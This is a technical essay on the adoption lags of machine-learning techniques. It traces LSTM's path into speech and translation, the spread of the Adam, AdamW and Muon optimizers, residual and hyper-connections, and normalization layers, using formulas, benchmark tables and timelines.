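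"Google's Neural Machine Translation System" (2016) reports 60% fewer translation errors than Google's earlier phrase-based system. This figure is based on human raters' scores from 0 to 6. The new system closed 58 to 87% of the gap in scores between the phrase-based system and human translators, depending on the language pair. The raters saw isolated sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, so the result may not hold for longer or harder text.

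*A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (Le and Schuster, 2016) announced Google's neural translation system on 27 September 2016. According to a timeline from Google's talk, the project started in September 2015 and had its first results on production data in February 2016. The team had expected the launch to take three years, but it took 13.5 months, about 6% of the nearly nineteen years since the LSTM paper.

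### Enabling conditions or slow diffusion?

Even people who know a technique thoroughly will get little from it if an enabling condition is missing. If the problem is slow diffusion, they will do well with it while everyone else ignores it.

In speech, the years up to 2008 mostly fit the first pattern. Schmidhuber, who was already convinced of LSTM's value, co-wrote both the forget-gate paper and the CTC paper, yet LSTM still only tied with the best systems on TIMIT. A company wouldn't rebuild a well-tuned recogniser just to match its existing results. This agrees with Griliches's finding that the size of the gain determined how fast farmers switched.

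But not all of the missing methods were essential. Google used LSTM in its speech recogniser before it added CTC, by training the network to make a prediction for each instant. *Fast and Accurate Recurrent Neural Network Acoustic Models for Speech Recognition* reports a relative improvement of 8% from later adding CTC and more detailed phoneme models. A determined speech lab could perhaps have started using LSTM before CTC was published in 2006.

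The tie and the record five years later both come from the same small set of recordings, so a shortage of data can't explain the gap. Increasing the network's size wasn't enough either. Making a single layer almost five times as large cut the error by only 0.9 points, while arranging about the same number of weights in three layers cut it by another 4.4 points.

Deeper networks needed more computing. Multiplying weights by passes through the data suggests that the three-layer network took about seven times as much arithmetic as the smallest one. But the 2008 result is an average over ten runs. If those networks were also small, the ten runs together used enough computing for a three-layer run, though a single long run takes more calendar time than ten short ones in parallel. Graves, Mohamed and Hinton got the idea of stacking from the success of deep feedforward networks. Part of the delay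 was therefore probably because researchers didn't try stacking when they had enough computing for it, at a time when few speech researchers expected much from neural networks.

Compute was a much harder limit in translation. A basic model for the English–French test took about six days to train on 96 graphics processors, and Google's production data were 100 to 1,000 times larger than the public sets. One ordinary layer had about 8.4 million weights, 800 times as many as the largest network of 1997. Running the finished model also took a lot of compute. Translating about 6,000 test sentences took 1,322 seconds on ordinary processors and 384 on Google's new custom chip. Google's own researchers had developed a sequence-to-sequence model, so the company can't have been slow to hear of the technique, but it still needed two years to get from their paper to a product.

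The clearest case of slow adoption is Google's voicemail service. It used Gaussian mixtures from its launch in 2009 until 2015, three years after Google had put neural networks into its phones. Beaufays says the old system was far behind the state of the art by then. Google already had the knowledge and the hardware, but someone still had to decide to replace a working product and collect suitable data.

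The 18 years divide roughly into three periods. For the first nine, LSTMs lacked parts they needed, chiefly the forget gate and a way to train on unsegmented speech. Over the next seven, they showed no clear gains, and there was little interest in neural networks. They then reached Google's phones only two years after the TIMIT record. Reading the literature faster would have helped mainly in the middle period, and only if it had led someone to try deeper networks.

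### Displacement by the transformer

LSTM did not stay dominant for long. The transformer paper appeared in June 2017, nine months after Google Translate switched to LSTM. *Citations Are Late* used a language model to classify 23,567 papers on sequence modelling, from the computational linguistics section of the preprint server arXiv, by their titles and abstracts. Recurrent models' share of these papers fell from a peak of 43% in 2016 to 7% in 2022, while transformers' share rose to 47%.

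The classification goes by a method's role, so an LSTM with attention still counts as recurrent. In a sample of 97 abstracts, a panel of language models matched human labels on whether a method relied on recurrence in 88% of the relevant cases. The shares are of research papers, and frontier labs may have switched earlier or later.

The transformer had a much easier start than LSTM because companies in 2017 already had the processors, training software, large text collections and confidence in neural networks that LSTM had lacked for most of its first fifteen years. LSTM's reputation outlasted its use in new research. Schmidhuber told Serious Science that by the end of the 2010s the 1997 paper was getting more citations a year than any other computer science paper of the twentieth century.

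## Optimizers: Adam from 2014 and the arrival of Muon in 2025

In 2016, Google Translate adopted an LSTM system trained partly with Adam, an optimizer then less than two years old. Most labs then kept using Adam, or its close variant AdamW, for most of a decade. Researchers proposed more than a hundred alternatives in that time, often claiming large speedups. Google trained PaLM with one of them, Adafactor, a 2018 relative of Adam designed to save memory. Muon differs from Adam more than Adafactor does, and it went from an online contest to use in a trillion-parameter model in nine months.

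### Adam's update rule

The simplest optimizer, gradient descent, multiplies the gradient by a number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameters. The same learning rate has to suit every parameter, even if some gradients are a hundred times larger than others. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, gave each parameter its own step size. For a parameter $\theta$ with gradient $g_t$ at step $t$, Adam computes

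$$\begin{aligned}
m_t &= \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t \\
v_t &= \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2 \\
\hat m_t &= \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t} \\
\theta_t &= \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}
\end{aligned}$$

The first line keeps a running average of the gradient, which researchers call momentum, and the second keeps a running average of its square. Both averages start at zero, which makes their early values too small, so the third line scales them up. The last line divides the average gradient by its typical size and multiplies the result by the learning rate $\alpha$. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

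Kingma and Ba suggested $\alpha = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$. If the first gradient is 0.2, then $m_1 = 0.02$ and $v_1 = 0.00004$, which bias correction turns into 0.2 and 0.04. The ratio $0.2/\sqrt{0.04}$ is 1, so the parameter falls by 0.001. A first gradient of 0.002 would give almost the same step. If the second gradient is −0.1, the ratio drops to 0.27 and the parameter falls by only 0.00027. Adam therefore takes shorter steps when successive gradients conflict than when they agree.

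Since the ratio rarely goes far above 1, $\alpha$ is roughly the largest step a parameter can take, and users can guess a sensible value in advance. Adam also requires no changes to the network or the data, and it only needs memory for two extra numbers per parameter. In a library that includes it, switching takes about one line of code. Google's translation team used the Adam implementation in the company's TensorFlow library for the first 60,000 training steps, then switched to plain gradient descent. They announced the system 21 months after the Adam paper. The original transformer was trained with Adam throughout.

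AdamW changes one term. Weight decay shrinks every parameter a little at each step, to stop the weights from growing too large. Users of Adam had been adding the decay term $\lambda\theta$ to the gradient, where Adam divided it by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ along with everything else, so parameters with large gradients hardly decayed. In November 2017 Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter proposed applying the decay separately:

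$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \alpha\lambda\,\theta_{t-1}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, each step removes a ten-thousandth of every weight, regardless of its gradient. Google's language model BERT used this form of decay within a year. Meta trained LLaMA with AdamW in 2023, and DeepSeek used it to train DeepSeek-V3 in 2024.

### Weak baselines

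Usually only the inventors of a new optimizer have tested it. In *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2020) ran an independent comparison of fifteen popular optimizers on eight problems. They tuned each optimizer with budgets of 1, 25, 50 and 75 runs under four learning-rate schedules. After 53,760 runs, they found no clear winner, and no optimizer consistently and significantly beat Adam. Trying several optimizers with their default settings worked about as well as tuning a single one. However, the problems were small, with the slowest taking about five and a half hours on one GPU, and none used a transformer.

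Three years later, *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) blamed stalled progress on the lack of a convincing way to compare optimizers, and introduced the AlgoPerf contest. Entrants supply only the training algorithm. The organisers run it on fixed hardware and measure how long it takes to reach set targets in tasks such as translation and speech recognition. In one division, they try five configurations from a single range that the entrant chose for all tasks. In the other, any time spent on tuning counts towards the result.

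Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues reported the first results in *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025). The best entry in the tuned division, Distributed Shampoo, trained about 28% faster than NAdamW, a 2016 variant of Adam. Only one entry in the other division beat the baseline, by 8%. The scoring took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight processors each, or more than five years on one machine, which few inventors of optimizers could afford.

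*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) ranked the next round's thirteen entries, each of which used one configuration for nine tasks. An entry of AdEMAMix, an optimizer that adds a slower running average to AdamW, came second with a score of 0.52. Its submitters had set the slow average to phase in over 500,000 steps, but the tasks were designed for at most about 113,000, so they had in effect accidentally submitted a well-tuned AdamW. A version in which the slow average was active scored 0.25 and came twelfth.

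*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) traced many of the gains claimed over AdamW in language model training to poor tuning of AdamW itself. Several papers had copied a learning rate of 0.0006 from GPT-3's recipe for models of around 100 million parameters. Tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast, the same speedup claimed for many rival optimizers.

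Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer by changing one setting at a time and keeping any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until no such change remained. For the bigger models they tuned only the settings whose best values shift with scale, and for the largest they extrapolated those values. They varied the amount of training data from one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount, about 20 tokens per parameter, which is a common rule for making the best use of compute. They defined speedup as the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number the other optimizer needs.

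| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | Measured, models up to 520 million parameters | Measured, 1.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2× | none of significance | not tested |
| MARS | 2× | under 1.2× on average | not tested |
| Soap | 1.4× | about 1.3–1.4× | about 1.1× |
| Muon | 2× | about 1.3–1.4× | about 1.1× |

The Soap paper tuned its baseline separately, and its claim was the closest to the truth. The Sophia paper also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but its code didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate look lower than it was. A reader of the paper would have had little chance of spotting this.

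At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon was no longer clearly better than NAdamW, and neither improved the average score on ordinary benchmarks. Wen and colleagues extrapolated that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the basic amount of data.

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained about 2,900 models in a similar study and got a different ranking. AdEMAMix and MARS outperformed Muon at 720 million parameters. AdamW did relatively better in longer runs and eventually passed Soap. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. Semenov's team did most of its tuning with small batches, whose gradients are noisy, and both AdEMAMix and MARS average out noise. A lab with thousands of chips uses much larger batches, so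 it couldn't assume that the winner of either study would be the best choice for its own models.

Inflated claims delay verification of good techniques as well as bad ones. If ten papers each report a twofold speedup and most of the gains disappear under fair tuning, a lab has good reason to ignore the next paper that reports one.

### What Muon does

Adam treats a weight matrix as a list of unrelated numbers. Muon works on the matrix as a whole. Any matrix of momentum $M$ can be written as $U\Sigma V^\top$, in which $U$ and $V$ contain directions and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ contains the strength of each one, its singular value. Muon replaces $M$ with $UV^\top$, which keeps the directions and gives them all equal strength. Mathematicians call this orthogonalizing the matrix. For example,

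$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

has singular values 1.9 and 0.1. If this were the first gradient, Adam would move all four weights equally, and the weaker direction would disappear from the update. Muon turns $M$ into approximately the identity matrix, in which both directions have strength 1.

Computing $U$ and $V$ exactly at every step would be too slow. Muon instead divides $M$ by its overall size to get $X$, and then applies a Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication:

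$$X \leftarrow aX + b\,(XX^\top)X + c\,(XX^\top)^2X$$

The coefficients are $a = 3.4445$, $b = -4.7750$ and $c = 2.0315$. Each round changes every singular value $s$ to $as + bs^3 + cs^5$ without changing the directions. In the example, five rounds change the singular values from 1.00 and 0.05 to 0.70 and 0.79. The result is rough, but it almost removes the nineteenfold difference in strength.

### From a speedrun to a trillion parameters

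Keller Jordan introduced Muon in October 2024 in the NanoGPT speedrun, an online contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. The code page, *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024), reports an improvement of over 30% in data efficiency for less than 3% extra running time. A weak baseline is unlikely to last in such a contest, because anyone who tunes the old method better can take the record. The blogger varunneal quotes Jordan as writing, "I only trust speedruns." However, Kasimbeg and colleagues point out in their 2026 report that entrants may change the network and the optimizer together, and that short runs can give a misleading picture of long ones.

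Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, tested Muon at larger scale within four months. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) found that its gains diminished as they trained larger models on more tokens, and they had to fix three things.

The original Muon had no weight decay, and some weights grew too large for the 16-bit number format to represent precisely. In a test with an 800-million-parameter model and 100 billion tokens, it learned faster than AdamW at first, but the version with weight decay did best in the long run.

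The size of Muon's updates also depended on the shape of the matrix. An orthogonalized matrix with $A$ rows and $B$ columns, where $A \le B$, has $A$ singular values of 1. Its squared entries therefore add up to $A$, and its $AB$ entries have a typical size of $\sqrt{1/B}$. As a result, wide matrices got updates that were too small, and narrow ones got updates that were too large. Moonshot multiplied each update by $0.2\sqrt{\max(A,B)}$, which brings it to about the size of an AdamW update. A lab can then reuse the learning rate and weight decay it has already tuned for AdamW, which removes much of the work of trying Muon.

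The last fix was to the distributed code. AdamW updates each number independently, so each chip can handle its own slice of a matrix. Muon needs the whole matrix, so Moonshot's version first collects the slices, which adds at most 25% to the communication between chips. *Dion* (2025) estimated that the repeated arithmetic in this version would become a bottleneck for a model like Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3. Kimi K2 is larger, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, built from many smaller subnetworks, and their smaller matrices take much less computation to orthogonalize.

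Moonshot used the result to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. In July, it released Kimi K2, trained with MuonClip, a variant of Muon that also limits the size of attention scores. According to the PyTorch project, the Chinese company Zhipu AI used Muon for GLM-4.5 and its 2026 successor, GLM-5.

| Use of Muon | Public by | Months after the speedrun record | Total parameters |
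|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | October 2024 | 0 | 124 million |
| Moonlight | February 2025 | 4 | 16 billion |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 9 | 1 trillion |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 9 | 355 billion |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 16 | 744 billion |

Kimi K2 was among the strongest open models at its release but behind the best closed ones, so the lag to first frontier use was nine months only if "frontier" is defined generously. Muon can have taken very little of that time to spread to Moonshot, which had tested, fixed and scaled up the optimizer by month four. In the remaining five months, Moonshot had to develop MuonClip and train a far larger model.

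### Is the gain real at frontier scale?

Moonshot estimated that Muon needs 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss. It tuned the AdamW baseline with a grid search, so a weak baseline doesn't obviously explain the result. But the estimate comes from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and Moonshot's fitted curves suggest that the advantage shrinks as compute grows. With compute $C$, the loss falls as $C^{-0.052}$ for Muon and slightly faster, as $C^{-0.054}$, for AdamW.

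Later tests at larger scale are more favourable to Muon than Wen and colleagues' extrapolation. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon matched or beat AdamW on two mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 72 billion parameters. Those runs used up to about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, roughly eight times the compute of the 7-billion-parameter run in which Wen and colleagues predicted Muon would fall behind. They also used far more data per active parameter, and Wen and colleagues had found that Muon's speedup grows with data but shrinks with model size. Muon kept improving with larger batches, while AdamW didn't. This matters to big labs because larger batches let them use more chips at once and finish a run sooner.

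The shrinkage may be fixable. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) link it to standard weight decay in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*. When they instead held the size of each weight matrix and its updates constant, a method they call Hyperball, Muon gave a speedup of 20 to 30% on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) disputes the usual explanations and attributes the method's behaviour to a larger effective learning rate early in training. If that is right, better tuning of an ordinary optimizer might capture some of the gain.

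Muon also depends on tuning more than Adam does. It came sixth in the 2026 round of AlgoPerf. When Kasimbeg and colleagues chose the best of 100 configurations separately for each task, Muon's average speed score was 1.97, against 1.51 for NAdamW, a variant of Adam. With one configuration for all tasks, Muon scored 0.93 and NAdamW 0.99. Frontier labs tune for a single task, so the first comparison is closer to their situation, while the second is closer to that of most other users.

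Muon's mainstream use cannot yet be dated, partly because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose which optimizers they use for their best models. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) reports that most open models are still pretrained with Adam, and that switching such a model to Muon for fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage of training, makes the results worse. Moonshot had seen a similar effect. On a test of school mathematics, a model that used Muon for both stages scored 68.0 and one that used AdamW for both scored 64.6, but a model pretrained with AdamW and fine-tuned with Muon scored 62.1. A lab therefore gets little from Muon until it starts a new pretraining run.

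A lower pretraining loss may not lead to better results in later training stages. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that, in models with 60 million parameters, pretraining with Muon gave a better trade-off than AdamW between learning a new task and forgetting old ones, but only up to a certain amount of pretraining data. With more data, AdamW was better, and in larger models this reversal came with less data.

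## Residual connections, 2015 to 2017

A residual connection adds the input of a group of layers to the group's output. Researchers at Microsoft described it in December 2015, and the first paper showed a large benefit. By September 2016 Google was using it for translation, Microsoft for speech recognition and DeepMind for speech synthesis. Muon spread much less in its first nine months, and researchers still disagree about how much it helps two years after the speedrun record. Transformers have a residual connection around every attention and feed-forward step, so nearly all language models now depend on the idea.

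### Deeper networks that trained worse

In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), He, Zhang and colleagues trained plain convolutional networks with 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The 56-layer network made more errors, even on the images it was trained on, so the cause couldn't be overfitting (memorising the training data but failing on new data). In principle, the deeper network could have done at least as well by copying the 20-layer network and having its other 36 layers pass their input along unchanged, but training didn't find that solution.

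He and colleagues called this the degradation problem. Training for three times as long didn't solve it. They also doubted that vanishing gradients were to blame, because batch normalization kept the gradients at a healthy size. Their remedy was to change what a block of two or three layers has to learn:

$$y = x + F(x)$$

Here $x$ is the block's input and $F$ is the function that its layers compute. To pass the input along unchanged, the block only has to push the weights in $F$ towards zero, which is much easier than learning to copy $x$ through several nonlinear layers. The addition needs no new parameters and hardly any arithmetic, so plain and residual networks of the same size are easy to compare. These are their error rates on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes:

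| Layers | Plain | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

At 18 layers, the residual network learned faster than a plain one but ended up no more accurate. A lab that tried the idea only on a shallow network might well have dropped it.

### Why the identity path helps

Three months later, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, worked out what happens in a stack of such blocks. If nothing else alters the sum, the input to block $L$ is the input to any earlier block $l$ plus everything that the blocks in between have added:

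$$x_L = x_l + \sum_{i=l}^{L-1} F_i(x_i)$$

The gradient of the loss $E$ at the earlier block is then

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_l} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial x_L}\left(1 + \frac{\partial}{\partial x_l}\sum_{i=l}^{L-1} F_i(x_i)\right).$$

The gradient in a plain network can vanish with depth, as it does over time in a simple recurrent network. In a residual network, the 1 carries the gradient from later layers back intact, however small the weights are. The gradient could vanish only if the second term were close to −1 for every example in a batch, which is unlikely.

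"Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks" (2016) tested the effect of changing the direct path in a 110-layer network with 54 blocks, each of which adds a learned function $F$ to its input $x$. Halving $x$ at every block leaves $0.5^{54}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-17}$, of the direct signal, and training failed. Halving $F$ as well let the network train, but its error on CIFAR-10 rose from 6.61% to 12.35%. Passing $x$ through a learned linear map instead gave an error of 12.22%. That network could represent everything the original could, so the extra map must have made it harder to train.

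The original block also applied a nonlinear function after the addition, so the derivation held only approximately for it. Kaiming He and colleagues moved that function inside $F$, which cut the error of a 164-layer network from 5.93% to 5.46%. The derivation explains why very deep residual networks can be trained. It explains the original degradation less well, since the plain networks' gradients had looked healthy.

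### A public contest as verification

The 2015 paper reported that Microsoft had won that year's ImageNet competition with residual networks. Entrants trained on the same photographs, and a server scored their predictions on 100,000 test images. The main measure was top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct label isn't among a system's five best guesses. Microsoft's entry combined six residual networks of up to 152 layers and had an error of 3.57%, compared with 6.66% for GoogLeNet, Google's 2014 entry. Microsoft also won contests in locating and outlining objects. Replacing an older network with a residual one in the same object detector improved its score on COCO, a harder set of images, by 28%.

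That entry was itself a frontier system for image recognition, so by the usual definition the lag to first use was zero. Everyone else could rely on the contest for part of the verification. A rival could compare the score with several years of earlier entries without training anything, and didn't have to trust Microsoft's choice of baseline. The contest also took much less compute to run than AlgoPerf, because the organisers only had to score predictions.

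But the contest ranked whole systems, and the winner differed from its rivals in much more than the residual connection. Google's Inception-v3, which had no residual connections, did about equally well. By February 2016, Szegedy, Ioffe and colleagues had built residual versions of Google's networks and compared them with plain versions that needed similar amounts of computation (*Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning*, 2016). Top-1 error, which counts only the network's best guess, was 21.3% with residual connections and 21.2% without for the smaller pair, and 19.9% and 20.0% for the larger pair.

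These results led Szegedy and colleagues to question whether very deep image networks need residual connections, but they still recommended them because the residual versions trained much faster. They also found that when layers had more than about 1,000 filters, training could collapse until the network produced only zeros. Multiplying $F$ by 0.1 to 0.3 before the addition prevented this. Google's retest took about two months, and its reason for adopting the technique, faster training, differed from the one in the headline result.

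### From images to speech, text and games

Other vision researchers soon changed the design. In May 2016, *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) reported that a network with 16 wide layers was more accurate than thin networks with a thousand. In August, *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016) gave each layer the outputs of all the layers before it, so a ten-layer network has 55 direct connections instead of 10. In November, *Identity Matters in Deep Learning* (Hardt and Ma, 2016) called it an emerging design principle that each layer should easily be able to pass on its input unchanged. Hardt and Ma also proved that training has no bad local optima in a simplified, linear residual network. By then, residual connections were in use well beyond vision.

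Three teams working on other kinds of data published systems with residual connections in September 2016. At Microsoft, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues adapted a 49-layer residual network to recorded telephone conversations (*The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, 2016). It got 6.9% of words wrong, the best result of any single network they tried, while a 14-layer network with more than twice as many parameters got 7.6% wrong. The next month, they announced in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) that a combination of networks had matched professional transcribers. The revised paper reports error rates of 5.8% for the system and 5.9% for the transcribers. Microsoft kept the residual network in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (2017) and dropped the 14-layer one.

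DeepMind's speech generator, described in *WaveNet* (van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues, 2016), needed many layers to take in enough audio at once. It predicted audio one sample at a time, at 16,000 samples a second or more. Each set of ten layers covered 1,024 samples, or about a fifteenth of a second at 16,000 samples a second, so covering a quarter of a second took about forty layers. The model used residual connections to speed up training and make this depth possible, but the paper included no comparison without them.

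Wu and colleagues on Google's translation team found that ordinary stacks of LSTM layers worked well up to four layers, barely at six, and very poorly beyond eight, so they added residual connections to their eight-layer stacks. Their project was three months old when the residual paper appeared, so they could add the technique during development. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018) describes the most successful recurrent translation models as making extensive use of residual connections or highway connections, which are similar but gated.

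In June 2017, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) put a residual connection around each part of every transformer layer, for a total of 30 in the original model. Each part had an output of 512 numbers, the same size as its input, so that the two could be added. In October, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go with a deep residual network.

| System or paper | Field | Public by | Months after the residual paper |
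|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet | images | February 2016 | 2 |
| Identity mappings | images | March 2016 | 3 |
| Wide residual networks | images | May 2016 | 5 |
| DenseNet | images | August 2016 | 8 |
| Microsoft speech recognition | speech | September 2016 | 9 |
| WaveNet | speech | September 2016 | 9 |
| Google's translation system | text | September 2016 | 9 |
| Transformer | text | June 2017 | 18 |
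| AlphaGo Zero | games | October 2017 | 22 |

Transfer to speech and text thus took about seven months longer than Google's first retest on images. Researchers spent part of that time building complete systems around the technique. The last two rows are weak evidence of slow adoption, because most of the delay came before the transformer and AlphaGo Zero were invented. Microsoft had developed the technique, but its speech group had no visible head start and published in the same month as Google and DeepMind.

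### Why it spread so quickly

The basic change takes one line of code, which makes the block return `F(x) + x` instead of `F(x)`. Blocks that change the size of their data may need an extra step to make `x` the same size as `F(x)`, but He and colleagues could use standard software and didn't have to change the optimizer. Muon, by contrast, needed new distributed code before Moonshot could use it at scale.

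Testing residual connections also took little compute. The 152-layer network used 11.3 billion multiply-adds per image and trained for at most 600,000 steps of 256 images. Counting the backward pass as twice the forward pass, this comes to about $10^{19}$ operations, roughly a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. The larger of the two original transformers used about twice as much compute and trained in 3.5 days on one machine with eight processors, and the smaller trained in 12 hours. A team could therefore test an architectural change at full size within days or weeks and put it straight into its best model, with hardly any wait for a training run.

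Released code probably mattered less to the big companies than to smaller groups, for whom it saved more work. Google had finished its own retest of residual connections by February 2016, before Kaiming He and colleagues linked to code in their March paper. The wide and dense networks also came with code.

The size of the gain seems to matter more, as it did for hybrid corn. A team whose network stopped improving at six layers could see the benefit in a single run, without the careful tuning needed to show that a new optimizer beats a well-tuned AdamW. Google's image networks already trained well without residual connections, and adding them barely improved accuracy.

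### Seven months older, or eighteen years

The lag is longer if it starts with a related technique. In May 2015, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, proposed layers of the form

$$y = T(x)\,H(x) + (1-T(x))\,x$$

where $H$ is an ordinary layer and $T$ is a learned gate between 0 and 1. When $T$ is near 0, the input passes through almost unchanged. They trained networks of up to 100 layers on handwritten digits and had a 900-layer one in progress. A longer paper, *Training Very Deep Networks* (2015), followed in July.

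The gate in highway networks comes from LSTM, which applies it over time steps instead of layers. The original LSTM cell resembles a residual block, and the version with a forget gate resembles a highway layer. The forget gate improved LSTM, but He and colleagues found that gating across layers increased error. Their 110-layer network had an error of 8.70% with highway-style gates, even after they tuned the gates' starting values, and 6.61% without them.

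| Counting from | To Google's translation system | To the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 1997 | nearly 19 years | nearly 20 years |
| Highway networks, May 2015 | 16 months | 25 months |
| Residual networks, December 2015 | 9 months | 18 months |

December 2015 is the best starting point if removing the gate was what made the idea work. The ablation supports that, although the inventors of the version without gates ran it. Contemporaries didn't always distinguish clearly between highway and residual networks. Xiong and colleagues, for example, described the residual network as one that adds "highway connections". The highway paper reported tests only on small image sets, so it lacked the kind of public result that drew rivals' attention to Microsoft's paper.

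The eighteen years from LSTM to residual networks are mostly not an adoption lag, because the degradation problem that residual networks solved arose only once researchers could train feedforward networks with dozens of layers. Few could do so until better starting weights and batch normalization made it possible.

### Hyper-connections and DeepSeek-V4

The basic connection changed little for almost a decade. *mHC-SSM* (2026) still calls residual connections ubiquitous in large language models. The main recent challenger is the hyper-connection, introduced in 2024, which replaces the single stream $x$ with several parallel ones. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) gives the update as

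$$x_{l+1} = H_{\text{res}}\,x_l + H_{\text{post}}^\top F(H_{\text{pre}}\,x_l).$$

Each row of $x_l$ is one stream. $H_{\text{pre}}$ combines the streams into an input for the layer, $H_{\text{post}}$ distributes the layer's output among them, and $H_{\text{res}}$ mixes the old streams. With one stream and every $H$ equal to 1, this is the 2015 residual block.

The mixing brings back the problem that the identity path had solved. If $H_{\text{res}}$ enlarges the signal by 10% per layer, the signal grows about 335-fold over 61 layers. *mHC* (2025), a paper from DeepSeek, reports that such growth, or similar shrinkage, makes large training runs unstable, and that the wider stream also increases memory traffic. Its version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires the entries of $H_{\text{res}}$ to be non-negative and each row and column to sum to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted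 average of the old ones, so repeated mixing can't make the signal explode.

Raschka, who writes about model architectures, dates the mHC paper to 31 December 2025 and notes that its experiments went up to 27 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V4 was out by 26 April 2026, when *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (jianyuh, 2026) described its use of mHC. The lag was under four months, though the lab was using its own technique, and at least sixteen months counting from the original hyper-connections. Both the Pro and Flash versions of DeepSeek-V4 have four streams. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from September, includes a "single-pass" version of mHC.

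DeepSeek-V4's use of the technique counts as frontier use only if the strongest open models count as frontier systems. The same condition applies to Kimi K2's use of Muon. There is no public evidence on whether the closed labs' 2026 models use the technique.

It is also unclear how much the extra streams contribute. 机器之心's *DeepSeek mHC多流残差坍塌失效了？* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news outlet, reports that reading and writing concentrate on about two of the four streams. Removing the weakest read and write paths lowered the average score on six tasks by at most 0.38 percentage points. In layers 22 to 42 the mixing was close to the identity, so each stream passed through almost as it would through an ordinary residual connection.

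## Normalization layers, 2015 to 2026

The residual networks of December 2015 also used batch normalization, which two Google researchers had published ten months earlier. A normalization layer rescales the numbers passing through a network to keep them in a standard range. Without it, small changes in early layers can grow through later ones until training becomes slow or fails. Researchers have since changed which numbers they normalize, the formula they use, and where in the network they apply it. Some of these changes reached a leading system immediately, while others took years.

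### Three ways to normalize a vector

A layer outputs a list of numbers for each training example, and each position in the list is a feature. Batch normalization compares a feature's value $x$ with the values of the same feature across the whole batch. If those values have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the output is

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta.$$

As in Adam, $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$, so it can restore the original values if those work better.

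Layer normalization uses the same formula but takes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from all the features of a single example. RMSNorm (root mean square normalization) also works on a single example but doesn't subtract the mean. For $d$ features and learned scales $g_i$,

$$y_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}.$$

Take the vector (5, 11, 13, 19). Suppose that its four features have means of 3, 11, 17 and 15 across the batch, and standard deviations of 2, 4, 4 and 2. With every scale at 1, $\beta$ at 0 and $\epsilon$ left out, the results are:

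| Method | Statistics | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | each feature's mean and deviation in the batch | (1, 0, −1, 2) |
| Layer normalization | the vector's mean, 12, and deviation, 5 | (−1.4, −0.2, 0.2, 1.4) |
| RMSNorm | the vector's root mean square, 13 | (0.38, 0.85, 1.00, 1.46) |

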